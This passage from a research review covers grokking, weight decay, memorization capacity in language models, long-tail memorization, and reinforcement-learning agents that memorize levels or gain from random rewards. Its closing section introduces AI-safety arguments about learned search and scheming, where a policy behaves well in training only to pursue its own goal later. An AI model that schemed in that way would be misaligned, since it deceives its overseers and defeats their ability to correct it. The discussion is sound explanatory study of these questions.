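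They also trained a two-layer network on modular arithmetic without weight decay, and its weight norm rose as it grokked. Their loss was the squared distance from a fixed target, so the network could not keep lowering it by making its outputs larger. The later solution seems to have had the larger norm for much the same training outputs, which is a counterexample to the idea that training always moves toward smaller weights. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) proves that large starting weights and a small weight decay produce the delay in generalization in several settings, and notes that other pressures late in training could replace weight decay.

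Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding error kept Nanda and colleagues' networks from generalizing without regularization. After a network has fit its training set, the easiest way to lower the usual classification loss is to scale up all the logits, which changes none of its answers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 2^(−23) to 1 gives exactly 1. So once the right answer leads every other by about 16 logits, the computed loss is exactly zero, the part of the gradient that comes from the right answer vanishes, and learning stalls.

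Prieto and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, which avoids the rounding error. Networks that had been stuck at chance on 40 percent of the pairs then grokked without weight decay, while their weight norm rose substantially. Second, they removed the part of each update that only scales the weights up or down. This eliminated the delay, and a transformer learned modular subtraction perfectly within 400 steps. They think weight decay helps mainly because it counteracts this useless scaling.

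Varma and colleagues' account concerns the weight norm at a given level of confidence. Confidence was also rising in these runs, so the rising norm is weaker evidence against their account than it seems. The experiment still shows that networks can find the rule without an explicit penalty on their weights.

Recent small experiments suggest that weight decay, though not strictly necessary, often determines whether networks grok. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with 12,000 parameters learned addition modulo 10 in 20 percent of runs without weight decay, in 90 percent with a decay of 0.1, and in none with a decay of 1. For addition modulo 31, *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports grokking in every run with a decay of up to 0.003, but no grokking within 15,000 epochs in five runs without decay. Weight decay may also help a network keep what it has learned. In *Late-Stage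 Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), perceptrons trained without it grokked and then lost the ability to generalize, although their training data had not changed. With a small decay, test accuracy stayed high.

### One effect or two?

Grokking resembles double descent over training time, since in both cases test performance improves after the network has fit its training data. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, propose that they are the same effect. In their model, a network learns several patterns, and the share of training examples that pattern *i* gets right grows with time *t* as

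*p_i*(*t*) = γ_*i* / (1 + exp(−α_*i*(*t* − *b_i*))),

where γ_*i* is the highest share it can reach, α_*i* is its speed and *b_i* is the time at which it grows fastest. There are three patterns: a quick heuristic that generalizes well, a slightly slower one that overfits, and a slow one that generalizes well and eventually takes over. If the heuristic is fairly good and the slow pattern is imperfect, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. If the heuristic is poor and the slow pattern is perfect, the result is grokking.

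Davies and colleagues used this idea to predict that grokking, like double descent, should occur as models grow as well as over time. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97, all for the same number of steps. As width increased, training accuracy became high first, and test accuracy followed only in wider networks. They also found that the networks learned early in training that 0 divided by anything is 0. This heuristic briefly lifted test accuracy above chance, before overfitting pushed accuracy on the other questions below chance. Power and colleagues had thought grokking might be distinct from double descent partly because they saw no such rise and fall in accuracy.

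The model assumes a preference for the slow pattern, however, so it describes the shape of the curves without explaining what training prefers or why. Grokking and double descent also depend on noise differently. Grokking occurs on modular addition, which has no wrong labels, but double descent over training time disappeared with clean labels in the experiments in *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), as it had for Nakkiran and colleagues. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) objects that differences in learning speed cannot explain why a network generalizes well while it still fits every wrong label. Such a network has to keep the memorized noise, whereas in grokking the rule replaces the stored table. The two effects may still have something in common. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) applies one measure of effective parameters to both and finds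 in each case that the late improvement comes as the network's complexity on test inputs diverges from its complexity on training inputs.

### Language models

A language model usually trains on most of its text only about once, so it does not spend thousands of epochs on examples it already fits. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, still looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on one group of texts levels off and accuracy on related test questions rises later. The delay was longer for groups that took longer to learn, and they found no single moment when the whole model switched.

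Li and colleagues use a weaker definition of memorization than the one used for modular addition. They count a text as memorized once its loss is low and stays low, which they acknowledge can happen before the model has read that text. They also group the test questions by when the model begins to answer them consistently, so each group's accuracy has to jump at some point, and only the timing of the jump is informative. Before testing each checkpoint, they trained it further to follow instructions. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026), which looks for delayed learning of grammar instead, points out that this kind of extra training makes it unclear whether the pattern comes from pretraining alone.

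Li and colleagues tracked which of the model's specialist subnetworks handled each text. After the loss on the texts had leveled off, similar texts came to use more similar routes through these subnetworks. This is consistent with the model relying more on shared computation, but nobody has identified a rule in those routes like the one Nanda and colleagues found for addition.

Modular addition is also an unusually clean case because one exact rule covers every pair of numbers. Varma and colleagues argue that the sharp switch from table to rule depends on having no intermediate circuits between an inefficient table that is learned quickly and an efficient rule that is learned slowly. A language model must learn spelling, grammar, arithmetic and much else, and they expect its circuits to vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

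## How much language models store, and why some storage helps

The networks in the 2016 experiment had enough capacity to store a table of their training labels many times over. But large language models train on far more text than they could store, so it matters how much they can hold and what they keep.

### Capacity on random text

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, carried the random-label test over to text. They trained small transformers of the GPT-2 type on sequences of 64 tokens, the word-like units that language models read. They drew every token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. No token helps to predict another, so any success at predicting the training sequences must come from memory. The amount of memory in bits is

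*N* · *S* · log₂ *V* − Σ −log₂ *p*(*x_i*),

where *N* is the number of sequences, *S* their length, *V* the size of the vocabulary and *p*(*x_i*) the probability that the trained model gives to sequence *i*. The first term is the length of a plain table of the data, and the second is its length after compression with the model.

As the dataset grew, the amount memorized rose to a ceiling of about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. A model with 6.86 million parameters held about 25 million bits, or 36,000 sequences. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra digits stored very little. When Morris and colleagues varied sequence length, the ceiling predicted the amount memorized to within 1.7 percent on average. The capacity figures are lower bounds, since gradient descent may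 not find the most efficient way to store the data.

The number of bits stored per parameter depends on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* applies the same method to random labels and gets about 0.78 bits per parameter, though capacity again grows roughly in proportion to model size. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) notes that such estimates hold for particular dataset sizes. In its experiments, the smallest width that allows perfect memorization grows only as the logarithm of the number of items. If the items are random and the depth and vocabulary are fixed, this trend must eventually fail, because the number of bits to store grows in proportion to the number of items, much faster than the parameter count would.

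### Real text past the limit

With real text, a model can also predict a passage well because it knows the language. To subtract this knowledge, Morris and colleagues used a reference model, usually larger and trained on much more text. The trained model's memory of a passage *x* is then

log₂ max{*p*(*x*), *p*_ref(*x*)} − log₂ *p*_ref(*x*),

which is zero whenever the reference model predicts the passage at least as well.

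The amount that models memorized about their particular training data rose with the size of the dataset until it neared the model's capacity, and then fell. Test loss got worse as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly beyond that point, a pattern called double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room left to store passages separately has to share information between them, which makes it generalize. They call this change grokking, though they compare models trained on datasets of different sizes rather than following one model through training.

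The measurements show that models rely more on shared patterns when capacity is scarce, but they leave open whether training favors patterns or memorization when capacity is plentiful. Models with spare room memorized individual passages even though English has plenty of patterns, which seems to count against a strong preference for rules. However, a model that learned the patterns first and then memorized its training set would produce the same curve, because test loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

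Past the limit, models memorize some passages more than others. In a model with 20 million parameters, the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorized. Of the twenty most memorized passages, 17 contained non-English text, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. However, a model's ability to reproduce a passage is weak evidence that it has stored it. When trained on a large dataset without duplicates, models completed training passages word for word about as often as passages they had never seen.

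### Counting facts instead of words

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured the storage of facts. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender. Together these choices carry 47.6 bits. The models also had to learn which of 160 million possible names were in use, so a set of *N* people contains

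*N* · (log₂(160,000,000/*N*) + 47.6) bits.

For 10 million people that is 51.6 bits each, or 516 million bits in total.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters stored a peak of about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Reaching this peak took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the peak fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

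The two estimates measure different things. Morris and colleagues counted every bit of every token, in data where the model had nothing else to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. They usually presented each fact in many wordings, and further training could then teach the model to answer questions about it. Memorizing a fact word for word does not guarantee this. The amount of training also differed. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on 2,048 sequences at a time, which would have repeated each sequence in a dataset of 36,000 about 57,000 times.

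### A sum for one model

Meta's Llama 3 8B (2024) has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, or 0.002 bits per training token. Even if its general knowledge of language left only one bit of uncertainty per token, storing the training text verbatim would take 15 trillion bits, more than 500 times its capacity.

A table of facts is a different matter. The rates from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give the following rough figures for 8 billion parameters, leaving out the bits for names:

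| Condition | Bits per parameter | Biographies stored |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 | 336 million |
| 100 exposures | 1 | 168 million |
| 100 exposures, with seven times as much junk text | 0.05 | 8 million |

The last row comes from an experiment in which seven eighths of the training text was useless. The useless text reduced the model's capacity for useful facts by a factor of 20, but by only a factor of two when a special marker was added to the useful text, so models can learn which sources are worth storing.

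Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters, which has a capacity of 14 billion bits, could store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks. The estimate depends on a guess that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a much less optimistic estimate by Lu and colleagues, that storing every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that the space left for random facts is orders of magnitude smaller than the parameter count, mainly because structured knowledge takes up much of the rest. The table's figures are therefore best read as upper limits for a real model.

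This calculation also limits what we can learn from language models about whether networks prefer simple solutions to memorization. A language model may generalize because it lacks the capacity to store all its training data, whereas the image classifiers had enough capacity to memorize every training label.

### Why the best predictor stores single examples

Storage would be useful even if a model had unlimited space. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) starts from the observation that real datasets have long tails. Bird photographs, for instance, fall into a few common kinds and many rare ones, distinguished by species, angle and surroundings. Some kinds appear only once in the training set, and the rest of the data may not be enough to predict the label of that one example.

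An image that is the only one of its kind in the training set may be an outlier that will never recur, or it may represent a rare kind that makes up about one in *n* of all images, where *n* is the number of training images. The learner can't tell which from one example, so the best policy is to store the labels of all such images. Storing an outlier's label does little harm because hardly any new image will resemble it, whereas storing the label of a rare kind lets the learner correctly label every later image of that kind.

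Feldman turns this into a bound. In the simplest version, with correct labels, a learner's expected error is at least

best possible error + τ · E[number of singletons it gets wrong],

τ = E[α² (1 − α)^(*n*−1)] / E[α (1 − α)^(*n*−1)],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen kind. The ratio τ is the average frequency of a kind that has turned up exactly once. Feldman works it out for 50,000 examples of 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, under which the *i*-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Then τ is about 0.47/*n*, and about 17 percent of the examples are singletons. A learner that guesses among ten classes for all of them pays about 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or 7 percentage points of extra error, when the best possible error is about 15 percent.

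Feldman's argument only partly extends to wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its kind, the learner should store its label when that label is more likely to be right than any other, though it will sometimes store an error. If one example of a common kind is mislabeled, the other examples reveal the right answer, and storing the wrong label may do harm. The argument therefore does not justify fitting labels that are all random. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, adds that it is unclear how far the theoretical need for memorization applies to typical datasets.

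### Removing the memorized examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the argument on images. They define the memorization of example *i* as

Pr[right on *i* after training with it] − Pr[right on *i* after training without it].

Measuring this directly would take millions of training runs. The experiment instead used thousands of networks, each trained on a random 70 percent of the data, and compared those that saw an example with those that did not. The same networks also show how much each training image influences accuracy on each test image.

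On ImageNet, about 32 percent of the training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorized group also includes mislabeled and ambiguous images, which one would expect to be useless.

More specifically, the theory predicts that many memorized images each help with a few particular test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorized training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. The pairs covered 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these appeared in only one pair. Removing the paired training images lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 percent. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72 to 45 percent,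 which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

Some of this benefit comes from how people collected the data. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Memorizing such images helps only because the test set contains close matches. But more than 80 percent of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs showed similar-looking objects in different photographs. On MNIST, where digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples, there were only 35 pairs.

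On long-tailed data, the most accurate predictor combines a general rule with a table of stored examples, so stored examples in a trained network are not evidence that training lacks a simplicity pressure. Description length alone gives little reason to store singletons (examples of a kind that appears only once in the training data) in the network, because a rare label takes about as many bits there as in a separate list of corrections. The benefit of storing them in the network appears only on new examples. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that this benefit can go further, because a model may combine features from several memorized rare examples in ways it has never seen.

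### Writing a table into weights by hand

One way to test an explanation of how weights hold a table is to write such weights without training. Take a task in which every pair of input tokens (*a*, *b*) has an arbitrary label, numbered from 1. A network with one hidden neuron for each possible first token, plus one that is always on, can store every pair:

1. The weights from token *a* switch off every neuron except number *a*.
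2. The weight from token *b* to neuron *a* equals the label of the pair, so this neuron outputs the label's number, *v*.
3. Each label *c* gets the score 2*cv* − *c*², which is highest when *c* = *v*. The neuron that is always on supplies the second term.

This is a lookup table in the plainest sense, with one weight for each entry.

Trained networks can store random pairs even when they have fewer hidden neurons than possible tokens, so labels must share neurons. In a hand-coded network that does this, each label has its own combination of neurons, and the input weights keep all of them silent whenever that label is right. If 90 percent recall is enough, the capacity of hand-coded networks grows with size almost as fast as that of trained networks, but they hold only about a tenth as many pairs. When gradient descent sets the output weights, the gap shrinks to a factor of 3.5. Trained networks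 seem to mark a label with active neurons instead of silent ones, so they probably use a different method.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) gives a formula for layers that store facts at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. These layers need 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than earlier constructions. They also work inside a transformer, and swapping one for another changes which facts the transformer recalls. A table of facts can therefore be a separate, replaceable part of a model, although this does not show that training produces such a part.

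### One set of weights for both

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, solve a model in which a learner must both learn a rule and memorize facts. Most training labels follow a linear rule, sign(*w*\* · *x*), and a fraction ε are random "facts". During training, the facts look exactly like label noise, but the learner is scored on recalling them as well as on applying the rule to new inputs.

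A linear classifier cannot do both well. A kernel machine can, and for large problems its behavior depends on only two numbers, as if its similarity measure were

*K*(ρ) = μ₁² ρ + μ_\*² ρ²,

where ρ is the overlap between two inputs, equal to 1 when they are identical. Two different random inputs in *d* dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√*d*, so the second term nearly vanishes between them, at about 1/*d*. It matters only when the machine sees a training input again, which makes it a private memory for each example, while the first term carries the rule. Chatterjee and Zielinski's toy model, with its one shared feature and many private ones, divides the work in the same way.

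The balance between the terms affects whether a kernel can learn the rule and recall the facts at once. When 10 percent of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per dimension, the lowest possible error on the rule is 20.1 percent. A kernel derived from ReLU units could recall nearly all the facts with an error not far above that, but one derived from another common activation function could not do both. In experiments on CIFAR-10, fixed kernels showed the same trade-off, while deep networks that learned their own features largely avoided it.

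### Separating storage from reasoning in a language model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for such a division in trained transformers. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move in some direction. A direction that matters for many inputs has high curvature on average. A direction that matters for only a single memorized example may have high curvature for that example, but its average curvature over the data is close to zero.

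In the toy model with 100 examples, the average curvature is 100 times as large for the shared weight as for each private weight. Setting the private weights to zero erases the memorized answers, and the shared weight then gives the right answer even for examples whose training labels were wrong.

For a layer with weight matrix *W*, Merullo and colleagues found the directions *v_j* in which its inputs vary and the directions *u_i* in which the gradients at its output vary. They wrote the matrix as

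*W* = Σ *C_ij* *u_i* *v_j*ᵀ,

where each component has a curvature of about λ_*i* μ_*j*, the product of the average squared sizes along the two directions. They then deleted the components with the lowest curvature.

They first tried this on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with 10 percent random labels. Deleting low-curvature components from two layers cut the model's recall of the random labels from 81.6 to 3.5 percent. The share of those images it classified correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 percent, and accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0 to 71.7 percent. Like the addition network that had memorized wrong sums, the model could often still produce the right answer once the memorized one was removed.

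They then edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model. Its word-for-word recall of memorized passages from its training data fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent. Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text | 74–86% |
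| Arithmetic and mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy at naming companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent relative to the original model, while accuracy at naming countries' largest cities hardly changed. This fits Feldman's account, in which rare items need to be memorized individually. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, so the deleted components were used for more than recitation.

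The loss of arithmetic is harder to interpret. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have relied on stored sums, but Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that precise, sophisticated mechanisms could also have low average curvature if few inputs use them. For example, the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition would have low average curvature in a model that seldom adds. Curvature therefore distinguishes mechanisms that many inputs use from those that few inputs use, and a compact algorithm can be either kind.

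## Agents trained by reinforcement: memorized levels and random rewards

The networks described so far label images or predict text. A network that controls an agent computes a policy, a mapping from situations to actions. Arguments about learned search concern policies, so it matters whether the results for classifiers also hold for them.

Policies are often trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, but it is not told which action was right. Training then makes the actions that led to unusually high rewards more likely.

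### How a policy can be a table

A classifier gets the same training images whatever it answers, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next. An agent that always turns left may never see the right-hand side of a maze. An agent can therefore get a perfect score on its training levels without learning a sensible response to most of the situations they contain.

If a level always plays out the same way, the agent doesn't need to look at it, because a list of actions that worked once will work every time. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) note in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Brute, an algorithm that searches for such lists, had outscored the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. With 15 possible actions, storing each action takes log₂ 15 ≈ 3.9 bits, so a list of 500 actions takes less than 2,000 bits. Such a list is a lookup table whose only input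 is the time step, and is useless on any other level.

An agent can also look up its observations in a table. *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability* (2021) gives a small example that amounts to a set of machines with two buttons each, where every button has a fixed payoff chosen at random between 0 and 1. The best policy is to try both buttons and then keep pressing the one that paid more. Another policy also tries both, but then looks up the pair of payoffs in a list of the training machines. It presses the better button if the pair is on the list and the worse one if it isn't. The two policies do equally well in training, but on new machines the policy with the list always settles on the worse button.

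Rewards also carry less information than labels. A label from ten classes carries up to 3.32 bits. A reward that the agent either gets or doesn't get carries at most one bit, and if the agent succeeds only 1 percent of the time, it carries

−0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99 ≈ 0.08 bits.

That fraction of a bit may have to cover hundreds of actions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that language models typically get their reward only at the end of a long answer, so every token shares that reward. An agent therefore needs many attempts to fill in a table, but it usually gets them because it can replay the same levels thousands of times.

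### Mazes with random rewards

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues adapted the random-label test to agents that move through grid mazes, collecting objects with positive rewards and avoiding those with negative ones. The best possible score in every maze was 2.1. They trained agents on 10 to 10,000 levels and tested them on new ones.

In the randomized version, they reversed the sign of each object's reward with probability *p*, but only in the training levels. A reversed reward stayed reversed whenever the agent returned to that level, just as each image in the 2016 experiment kept its random label. With *p* = 0.5, an object's appearance doesn't predict whether its reward is positive or negative, so an agent can do well only by memorizing each level. The table shows average scores in the simplest mazes for the three best agents with a convolutional network.

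| Training levels | Real rewards, training | Real rewards, new levels | Random rewards, training | Random rewards, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The agents memorized 1,000 levels with random rewards almost perfectly. When the same kind of network trained on 1,000 levels with real rewards, it scored 2.0 on new levels, so it learned something general even though it had the capacity to memorize the training levels. When it trained on only ten levels, it got the same perfect training score but failed on new levels. The network's capacity was the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the number of training levels.

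Reversing 20 percent of the rewards gives a mixture of rule and exceptions. Increasing the number of training levels from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the training score from 2.0 to 1.6 but raised the score on new levels from 1.1 to 1.5, as expected if the agent could not memorize all the exceptions and relied more on the rule. But with 10,000 levels, a larger convolutional network scored higher both in training (1.8) and on new levels (1.7), so more capacity to memorize exceptions did not weaken the rule.

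Perceptrons fit 10,000 random levels slightly better than the ordinary convolutional network, but with 1,000 levels and real rewards they scored only 1.6 on new levels. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks suit the regular game because they apply the same filters everywhere and an object in that game has the same value wherever it is.

Adding randomness to the controls did not reveal which agents had memorized their levels. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This defeats Brute, but agents that had memorized their mazes still scored well on them. They had presumably stored what to do at each place in each maze, which works even after a small detour.

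### How many levels it takes

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how much variety agents need. They built CoinRun, a video game that can generate billions of levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right, which is its only reward. They also generated random mazes in which the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by the same type of convolutional network, with added memory for the mazes.

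| Training levels | CoinRun, training | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.4 |

The gap between performance on training levels and on new levels nearly disappears with 16,000 training levels in CoinRun, but only with 64,000 or more in the mazes. The number of levels needed to stop overfitting therefore depends on the game. A smaller network did worse on new CoinRun levels and still had a visible gap at 16,000.

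The 66.6 percent in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because in a later version of CoinRun a policy that received no input from the screen still earned half the maximum reward.

All the CoinRun agents trained for the same number of steps, so those with more levels practiced each one less. The agent with unlimited levels played about 2 million of them. At that rate, an agent with 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, and an agent with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times. Adding levels therefore makes a lookup table of memorized levels both longer and harder to learn, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

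In a harder variant with coins scattered across the level, a general policy outperformed memorization even on the training levels once there were enough of them. The average training score was 14.0 with 100 levels, fell to 10.4 with 1,600, and rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Scores on new levels rose throughout, from 2.2 to 15.9. Memorization evidently worked well for 100 levels and less well for 1,600, while agents with many more levels learned skills that helped on all of them. This resembles the critical dataset size in modular addition. However, these agents had not finished training, so their scores partly reflect how fast they learned.

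Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise in training scores to the mix of easy and hard levels, which acts as a curriculum. They also found that random actions during training improved generalization more than dropout, weight penalties or data augmentation. In the mazes used by Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, sticky actions and random starting positions helped only a little, so the benefit seems to depend on the game.

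The group then extended the test to Procgen, a set of 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) report in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. In a separate experiment, agents always played the levels in the same order, much as in an ordinary Atari game. They became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general. When trained on 500 levels, larger networks generalized better, even those with about 16 times as many parameters, which matches the results for image classifiers.

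Later work has not overturned these experiments, which are several years old. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found evidence of implicit regularization, meaning that even with no added penalty, agents generalized better than their capacity would suggest. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still warns that a policy trained on one map, traffic pattern or simulator may fail on another, and recommends testing on different scenarios as well as different random seeds.

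### Random rewards in language models

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that sounds like a random-label test for language models. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, by flipping a coin to decide whether each answer earned a reward. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Models from the Llama and OLMo families mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

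This is not a random-label test, because memorizing cannot increase the model's expected reward. Each answer gets a new coin flip, so every policy earns the same reward on average. In the mazes, by contrast, the random rewards were fixed for each level, and memorizing them raised the score to nearly the maximum. A true counterpart would assign each question a fixed random answer and reward the model for giving it. Shao and colleagues came closer in another run, which rewarded fixed wrong answers and raised accuracy by 24.1 points. But they took those answers from the model's most common mistakes, so the answers were far from random.

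It is still puzzling that coin flips help at all. The training method, called GRPO, has the model write several answers to each question and gives answer *i* the advantage

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards),

where *r_i* is its reward. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. With coin flips the average advantage is zero, so these changes should cancel out.

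Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move in one round. With a limit of 20 percent, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6. Under random rewards, clipping on average pushes the probability back when it moves past either limit. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it up. Training thus strengthens whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance, though some runs improved by chance.

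Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it had no way to run it. Before training, 65 percent of its answers contained code. It got 61 percent of those right, compared with 28 percent of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers containing code to as much as 95.6 percent. Much of the model's ability was evidently present before this training. Making every answer begin with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note on the same project, reports a gain of 19.4 points from changing the prompt to one unrelated to the task.

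Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the model had already seen the test questions. Given the first 60 percent of a MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. It never did this on a benchmark released later. They then trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, where only accurate rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from adapting to the prompt format. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) similarly proposes that random rewards switch the model to retrieving answers it memorized during pretraining.

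Neither leaked questions nor clipping seems to fully explain the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues calculate that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal, and they report gains in Llama models and QwQ as well. They suggest that random rewards harm stronger models less because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two versions of OLMo-2. One came from the end of ordinary pretraining, and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more specialized text. Both versions trained on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the later version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. When the earlier version had written them, the later one gained 4.5 and the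 earlier one 0.6. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance was the same for both versions, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

They also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised accuracy from 20.5 to 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23 percent. Typical gains were much smaller. The test problems were newly generated, so the model could not have memorized them. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) treats the cause of such gains as an open question.

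Whatever the mechanism, coin-flip rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model's improvement must draw on what it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning can therefore bring out a rule or a table that a pretrained model already contains, and this does not show which of the two it would produce in an untrained model.

### General policies that need no search

An agent that plays unlimited CoinRun levels almost never sees the same level twice, so memorizing levels would not help it. This variety favors learning a rule, but the rule can be very simple. Because the coin is always at the far right, a policy can earn the reward by running right and jumping over obstacles, without recognizing the coin, let alone comparing plans. Cobbe and colleagues say that success in Procgen mainly depends on recognizing important objects and making the right movements in response.

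Agents trained on unlimited random mazes solved 99.4 percent of new ones. These mazes seem more likely to require learned search, but the algorithm that generates them produces no loops, so an agent that keeps following one wall will eventually reach the goal, though it might run out of time in a large maze. An agent could also remember which corridors it has tried, or plan routes internally. Researchers can't tell from a high score on new mazes which method the network uses, and would have to examine its internal computation, as Nanda and colleagues did for modular addition.

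## Arguments from these results to learned search and scheming

An agent's score on new mazes does not show whether it searches, so several writers on AI safety have tried to predict this from the general tendencies of training. They argue that because networks generalize, training must favor simple solutions, which have short descriptions, and that a policy that searches is a short way to describe a great deal of good behavior. They add that such a policy may pursue a goal its programmers never intended. It may even scheme, meaning that it behaves well in training only because this serves its own goal, and plans to act differently later.

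In their 2019 paper, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues linked short descriptions to search. They argued that some tasks require a complicated policy, but training tends to favor less complex ones, so it should tend to produce compressed policies. One way to compress a policy is to store a method of searching for good actions instead of the actions themselves.

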